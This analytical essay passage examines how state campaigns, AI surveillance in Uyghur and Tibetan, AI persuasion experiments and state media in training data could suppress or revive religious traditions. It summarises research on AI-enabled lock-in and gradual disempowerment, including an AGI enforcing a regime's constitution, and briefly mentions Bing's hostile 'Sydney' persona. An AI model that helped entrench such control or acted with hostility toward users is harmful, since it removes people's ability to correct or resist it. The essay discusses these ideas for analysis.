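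Boarding schools probably affect more Tibetan children than monastery rules do. In 2021 the Tibet Action Institute, an exile campaign group, used official statistics to estimate that at least 800,000 Tibetans aged 6 to 18 were boarding, about 78 per cent of those at school. United Nations experts put the number at around a million in 2023. The higher figure seems to include children in boarding preschools, whose numbers are much less certain. China's government denies that this is forced assimilation and says that boarding is voluntary and suits a scattered population of herders, but parents have little choice where the government has closed the village school. Many rural Chinese children also board, though at much lower rates.

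The effect of boarding on religion depends on what happens when the pupils go home. The earlier boarding-school example used rates that nobody has measured, with 60 per cent of children at home and 10 per cent of boarders keeping their religion. At those rates, if 78 per cent of children boarded, 21 per cent of the next generation would keep their religion. If weekends and holidays at home raised the boarders' rate to 40 per cent, 44 per cent would.

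Tibetan Buddhists believe that senior teachers, or lamas, are reborn, and monks search for the reborn child, but the Chinese state claims the final say. In 1995 the Dalai Lama, Tibetan Buddhism's best-known leader, who has lived in India since 1959, recognized a six-year-old as the new Panchen Lama, another leading figure. The authorities took the boy away and installed a different one. The first boy has not appeared in public since. Rules from 2007 require government approval for such rebirths. Shortly before his ninetieth birthday in July 2025, the Dalai Lama said that only his own office could recognize his successor, and Beijing repeated that it must approve the choice. Two rival Dalai Lamas now seem likely, one of them backed by Beijing. The Soviet secret police also tried to put state-backed leaders in charge of an existing religion. From 1922 they helped a rival group of clergy, the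 Renovationists, take over the Orthodox Church's administration.

### Which AI tools are in use

The digital tools known to have helped put people in camps were mostly crude systems that matched files, numbers and faces and applied fixed rules. Officials did the interviewing. Newer language models could analyze the meaning of what people write or say, but there is much less evidence that police use them on minority languages.

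Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) report in *The party's AI*, an ASPI study of research programmes and purchasing notices, that large commercial models in China handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because so few customers use these languages. As a result, automated censorship misses many Uyghur and Tibetan posts. The state is paying to close this gap. A laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and says it aims to build a platform for the "prevention and control" of public opinion.

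| Tool | Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-file matching, Urumqi | leaked search results and analysis of the app | use on 1.2 million phones in 2017–18 |
| Joint operations platform | analysis of the app, leaked files and interviews | use in policing from about 2016 |
| Facial recognition | code in the app and checkpoint equipment | use in identity checks |
| Monitoring of opinion in minority languages | laboratory website, grants and research papers | development, with some testing |
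| Tibetan language models | a Lhasa city project and a purchasing notice, both from 2025 | models exist; use by police not shown |
| Satellite with on-board image analysis | company and university statements | traffic monitoring in Xinjiang; use against religion not shown |

Ryan and colleagues say that the government is "in some cases already testing" the language tools, but their examples mostly describe what laboratories intend to do, and laboratories seeking grants have reason to promise a lot. The Lhasa project lists "long-term stability" among its aims, an official phrase that usually means political control, but the stated aims do not show what the model does.

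Some products may be mainly for show. Tibetan users quoted in International Campaign for Tibet's *DeepZang* complained that an AI app of that name gave nonsensical translations and served to improve the leadership's image. Another Tibetan model, launched in November 2025, still had to register with regulators, according to Tibetan Review's *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (2025).

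### What surveillance hides

There are no independent surveys of belief in Xinjiang or Tibet, and running one would endanger the respondents. Empty mosques show that the penalties work but not whether people still believe, because Kuran's model predicts the same public silence whether private belief is strong or gone. Nobody has asked the Uyghurs a question about belief like the one in the 1937 Soviet census.

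Uyghurs who were 15 when the camps opened are now about 24, and many of them learned to pray before then. Many families must still have this knowledge, so a revival soon after the pressure ended would have plenty of teachers. It is less certain that children born since about 2012 have learned it. According to Zenz, most of the people listed as interned in local files were heads of households, their sons or other men, so some of these children grew up without the relatives who would have taught them.

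Uyghurs abroad can preserve part of the tradition, and more than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey. But the police app flags people with links abroad for investigation, which blocks the kind of help emigrants gave to temples in Fujian. Authorities detained a mother in Xinjiang and her son after she bought a new SIM card in his name to call her daughter, a student overseas. The Minzu laboratory also plans to monitor these languages in neighbouring countries.

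Tibetans have one advantage because exiled monks refounded several of the great monasteries in India and have trained teachers there for more than sixty years.

Much of what outsiders know, including some of the leaked lists, comes from exiles. People who escaped had often suffered more than most, and many campaign against the government, so their accounts are worth checking against police files.

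Islam will survive whatever happens in Xinjiang, and Uyghurs could relearn the Qur'an from Muslims elsewhere. Local practices are more vulnerable, especially pilgrimages to saints' shrines, because exiles cannot take the shrines with them. ASPI estimated that about 30 per cent of Xinjiang's important shrines, cemeteries and pilgrimage routes had been demolished. Rahile Dawut, the leading Uyghur scholar of the shrines, warned in 2012 that without them her people would soon "not have a memory of why we live here", according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Demolishing Faith*. She disappeared into detention in 2017.

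## Would AI-mediated influence be harder to reverse?

The campaign in Xinjiang needed a great many officials, even with its cameras and databases. Earlier campaigns also needed people to carry them out, and every tradition that outlasted a ban needed people to pass it on. Some researchers think AI could remove the need for people both in suppressing traditions and in passing them on.

### Culture without human carriers

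In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that culture has stayed roughly suited to people because it could not exist without them. They treat beliefs and practices as variants that compete to spread, as in biological evolution. A useful variant, such as a recipe or a way of settling disputes, spreads partly because the communities that hold it do well. A very harmful one usually disappears along with the community that holds it. The Shakers, for example, a celibate American sect, have only a handful of members left.

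AI systems can already write stories, choose what people see and discuss ideas with them. If they did most of this, an ideology could keep spreading after it had ruined its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to speed up cultural change, leaving people less time to learn which new ideas are dangerous.

Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then imitate it when given a few lines of instruction. But Sydney spread because people found it worth sharing, so it is weak evidence that culture doesn't need human carriers.

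Kulveit and colleagues compare a mild version of this future with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. In some ways, they write, these cultures are "more vibrant and expressive than ever", because modern tools connect distant communities and help artists produce more elaborate work. Yet these cultures are marginal within the states around them. Human culture could likewise flourish while AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, and people would have little say in how culture developed.

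The comparison fits the potlatch better than it fits Kwak'wala, which few people still speak fluently. Indigenous cultures also became marginal through conquest and boarding schools, whereas most people in Kulveit's scenario adopt AI because it is useful or good company. This difference matters for recovery because a government that enforces a culture with AI resembles the Soviet state with better tools, while people who choose AI systems that gradually change them are closer to the Catholics of Quebec.

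### Governments that enforce with AI

The Soviet state rarely knew what grandmothers taught at home, partly because finding out would have taken too much labour. Listening to one hour of conversation a day in a million homes would take 125,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Software that transcribes speech and detects prayers could do most of that work, and most homes already contain phones with microphones. There is no good evidence that police in Xinjiang or Tibet use software this way yet, but AI probably threatens the privacy of the home more than any other protection these traditions have.

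AI could also replace officials who waver, like those who protected the temples of northern Shaanxi. Gifts of cigarettes or a seat at a banquet would not influence a system that automatically froze a temple's bank account.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, list four past sources of instability in governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and rebellion from within. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove all four. For example, coups often succeed because soldiers join them or stand aside, and a government with loyal machines as soldiers would not face that danger.

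Governments have also eased campaigns because they needed the people they were persecuting. If AI systems had run Stalin's factories and fought his battles, he would have had less reason to tolerate the Orthodox Church during the war. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would depend less on its citizens' goodwill.

Some campaigns ended when the ruler died. In the fourteenth century BC, the Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop the worship of every god except Aten, the sun disc. He had other gods' names erased and built monuments with names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death the old worship gradually returned, and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that he might have prevented this if he could have enforced stability. But he reigned for only about seventeen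 years, so many people who remembered the old rites outlived him, as happened with Edward VI more than with Elizabeth I.

The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Mao's death opened the way for China's temples to return, but Stalin's led within a few years to Khrushchev's campaign against the churches. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. Coups, wars and elections apparently remove most dictators before old age does, so a ruler who lived for centuries would still need protection from them.

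In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how such a ruler might keep power. The government gives an AGI a constitution to enforce, stores copies of the AGI in many places, and regularly reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted. The government might also design its successors, whether digital minds or children, to approve of the regime, and would then hardly need surveillance. MacAskill thinks rulers could reach "lock-in escape velocity", where ten secure years give them time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty the next forty.

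The Soviet leadership had seventy years and control of the schools but did not manage this. Soviet leaders had no means of designing what the next generation would believe, as MacAskill could reply, but nobody has such means today either. Designing AI systems that reliably pursue their makers' intended goals is also an unsolved problem, though Finnveden and his co-authors expect that people could solve a simple enough version of it with time and effort.

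*AGI and Lock-in* says an institution could feasibly preserve certain goals for millions of years, including making sure that people revere a particular religion, but it does not claim that this is likely. It counts a feature of the future as locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out. By this definition, a population content with an imposed religion could be as locked in as one that hated it.

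Foreign intervention is the hardest of the four to remove. MacAskill mentions the Khmer Rouge, who seized Cambodia in 1975 and abolished religion. Vietnam invaded and ousted them less than four years later, and Buddhist monks from Vietnam helped ordain new Cambodian monks that same year. Foreign examples can also weaken a regime without an invasion. Caplan argues that Soviet Party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Only a world government, or something close to it, would remove every outside example. Without one, AI will make foreign books and broadcasts easier to translate, but also easier to block.

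### Influence that people choose

When Poland's police confiscated the copy of the Black Madonna, every congregation that saw the empty frame knew who had taken the picture. A man who gets into the habit of asking a chatbot for advice instead of his priest has nobody to blame. If he drifts away from his parish, a change of government will not bring him back, because no law kept him out. Quebec's Catholics also drifted away without a law keeping them out, so a change of government would not bring them back either.

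Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companions, tutors and therapists to spread because they can easily provide patience and attention, which are scarce among people. Bisin and Verdier's model shows how this could weaken a religion without anyone intending it. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of children kept their parents' belief, 50 per cent by learning it at home and 40 per cent by copying other adults. If a chatbot that never expresses a belief replaced those adults for half the children who did not learn at home, the share would drop to 70 per cent. Nobody has measured how often children copy chatbots as they copy adults, and a chatbot built by a church could have the opposite effect.

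Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that such changes hide themselves because culture shapes the wants people use to judge it. People notice when they lose a job or their vote stops counting, but a society could drift towards something its earlier members would have hated without feeling any loss. Sahoo concludes that boycotts, elections and public consultations would come too late, and proposes rules that apply before companies release AI systems with cultural influence. Citizens' assemblies with reserved seats for Indigenous peoples and linguistic minorities would set the priorities.

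The former East Germany offers some support for this idea. The *Plough* writer who grew up there, in a world that made sense without God, did not feel that anyone had taken something from her. But the idea applies to every culture, including ones that people later rejected. Catholic schools shaped what Quebecers wanted in the 1950s, and their pupils left the Church anyway. People can still judge their own culture by reading, travelling, or listening to older relatives. The idea is also hard to test if a lack of complaints counts as evidence for it.

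Simulations in Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) suggest that ordinary safeguards would only delay the point at which people could no longer regain control, from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. Those numbers depend on the equations chosen for the model, so they illustrate the argument but are not a forecast.

### How persuasive is AI, and for how long?

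The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from four experiments with 6,923 participants, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

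AI moved opinions by about 13 points compared with the control group, while ordinary people moved them by 4.7 and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and could win cash prizes. Training the debaters against the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

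The AI's advantage came mainly from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the trained debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the debaters.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months.

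Three other studies tested how long the effects of talking to AI last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) again measured political opinions in Britain. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked to models that argued either for following moral rules or for choosing whatever has the best consequences. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether talking to AI could make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong.

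| Study | What shifted | Time later | How much remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | political opinions | one month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | policy opinions | 5–10 months | about 15% |
| *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* | support for moral rules | two weeks | part of it |
| *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* | support for the best consequences | two weeks | no significant decline |
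| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | intellectual humility | two weeks | all of it |

Moral outlook and humility are closer than policy opinions to what a religion teaches, and changes in them seem to have lasted better. But two weeks is a short time, and the moral study had only about sixty people in each group.

The political results suggest that the effect on opinions fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 60 per cent of the effect disappeared every month, only 1 per cent would remain after five months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that 15 per cent did. The two studies used different models and topics, so this comparison is rough.

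Even a small permanent effect can add up when people talk to AI every month for years. Suppose each monthly conversation moves someone 10 points in the same direction. If 60 per cent of the accumulated shift fades between conversations, the total never exceeds about 17 points. If instead 1.5 points of each shift are permanent, that part alone adds up to 18 points in a year and 90 in five years. In practice the total would be smaller, because a person can only move so far and other people would be influencing them in the opposite direction.

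No experiment has come close to testing this. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for long-term studies to find out whether effects last, grow or decay. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a step towards this, with data on people who discussed climate change, health misinformation or their anxiety about mathematics with an AI over four weeks. By comparison, Soviet children spent about ten years at school and could still learn religion from their grandmothers at home.

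These experiments test a single conversation, and it is hard to say whether they overstate or understate the influence AI would have over an entire upbringing. Children have fewer settled opinions than the adults in these experiments, so years with an AI tutor could affect them more. But experimenters pay people to sit through the conversation, and outside the laboratory most people can stop listening.

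### State media in training data

A government can also influence AI systems that people choose freely, because the systems learn from web pages and many governments publish a lot of them. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched two large public collections of web text used to train models and found 118 million articles from state media. These made up 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025, but the share was much larger in some languages with little text online, including Uyghur (17.8 per cent) and Turkmen (8.3 per cent).

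The Uyghur figure counts all state-funded outlets, including Radio Free Asia, an American broadcaster that reports critically on China, so it is not the Chinese government's share. The study classes 58.5 per cent of the Uyghur state media pages as coming from outlets that a government controls editorially, which would be about 10 per cent of all Uyghur pages. Nearly all the remaining Uyghur pages in the collection could be neutral about religion or hostile to Beijing.

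Outlets under government editorial control accounted for 39 per cent of English-language state media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. Much of the latest increase occurred because independent broadcasters blocked web crawlers to keep their work out of AI training.

Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Waight and co-authors in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Li and colleagues also gave models articles from one country's state media along with questions about disputed territories, and the answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments write for foreigners.

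Evidence from chatbots in use is more mixed. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found no general preference for state media in the seven AI systems it examined. But when people asked in their country's language, the systems cited that country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. A citation does not show that the reader opened or believed the article.

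A government that influences people through AI has an aim, as the Soviet state did, but its influence reaches a user in Kashgar or Minsk as a helpful answer from a tool she chose. If she never learns that the government shaped the answer, she has no reason to resist it or to secretly teach her children something different.

Developers can act against state influence on language models by filtering training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that the developers of a European model filtered its Russian text before training because Russian law suppresses one side of some debates and a network of more than 190 websites was spreading pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. A government could use the same technique to filter out everything except its own view.

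### Why the predictions may be wrong

Soviet citizens heard state propaganda at school, at work and on the radio for decades, and few became convinced atheists. Poor lecturers may be part of the reason, and a chatbot has the advantage of being able to answer each user's particular doubts. The *Levers* study suggests that this advantage is limited, since conversations with AI were only 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a message written by AI. State atheism lasted in East Germany mainly because parents stopped baptising their children and teaching them the faith. The influence of AI may therefore depend less on how well it argues than on how much of a child's upbringing it takes over.

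People who distrust one chatbot can also try another, whereas a Soviet pupil could not switch to a school that taught religion. Several American and Chinese companies offer competing AI systems, and some publish models that anyone can download and alter. Competition gives less protection if the systems were trained on much the same web pages, or if a government allows only those it has approved.

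In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenario, society slides into powerlessness with little organized opposition. Jedlička notes that new technology has often provoked resistance, from the Luddites, who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. People also tend to resist perceived threats to their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. Because Europe, China and the United States regulate AI differently, Jedlička expects their paths to diverge, which would leave outside examples for people to compare.

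This is a fair criticism of the claim that decline would be worldwide and permanent. It is less reassuring about recovery, because resistance does not always restore what people have lost, as with German in the schools of Indiana and Ohio. An order to pray or not to pray also provokes reactance much more readily than a pleasant AI companion that happens never to mention God.

### AI as an aid to recovery

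AI could make traditions easier to store and relearn. Software that reads old handwriting could open the Ottoman archives to Turks who know only the Latin alphabet. Other programs could transcribe and index the Ikitsuki museum's videotapes of hidden Christian rites for anyone who wanted to revive them.

Speech software needs recordings, which small languages often lack. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud and used the recordings to train a system that transcribes the language. It keeps control of the data so that outside companies cannot use it without permission. Public broadcasters also help by publishing text. In the collection that Li and colleagues studied, editorially independent state-funded outlets supplied 6.8 per cent of the Māori pages and 6.4 per cent of the Scottish Gaelic pages.

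Tools that help people recover a tradition can also help the police. A program that transcribes Uyghur could help a child in Istanbul learn from her grandfather's recordings, but it could also help an official in Urumqi search phone calls for prayers. Families abroad who put recordings online to preserve them might also expose the relatives heard in them.

Communities may not want every tradition in a public model either. Using a model to generate Kwakwaka'wakw songs for anyone who asked would bypass the families who own the right to perform them. Sahoo's proposals would let communities refuse or set conditions on the use of their cultural materials in training.

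A model trained on little text will also make mistakes, and learners with no fluent speaker to correct them may pass the mistakes on. A very good model could give adults hundreds of hours of practice in Kwak'wala after the last fluent elders have died, but the language would still need parents who decide to speak it to their children.
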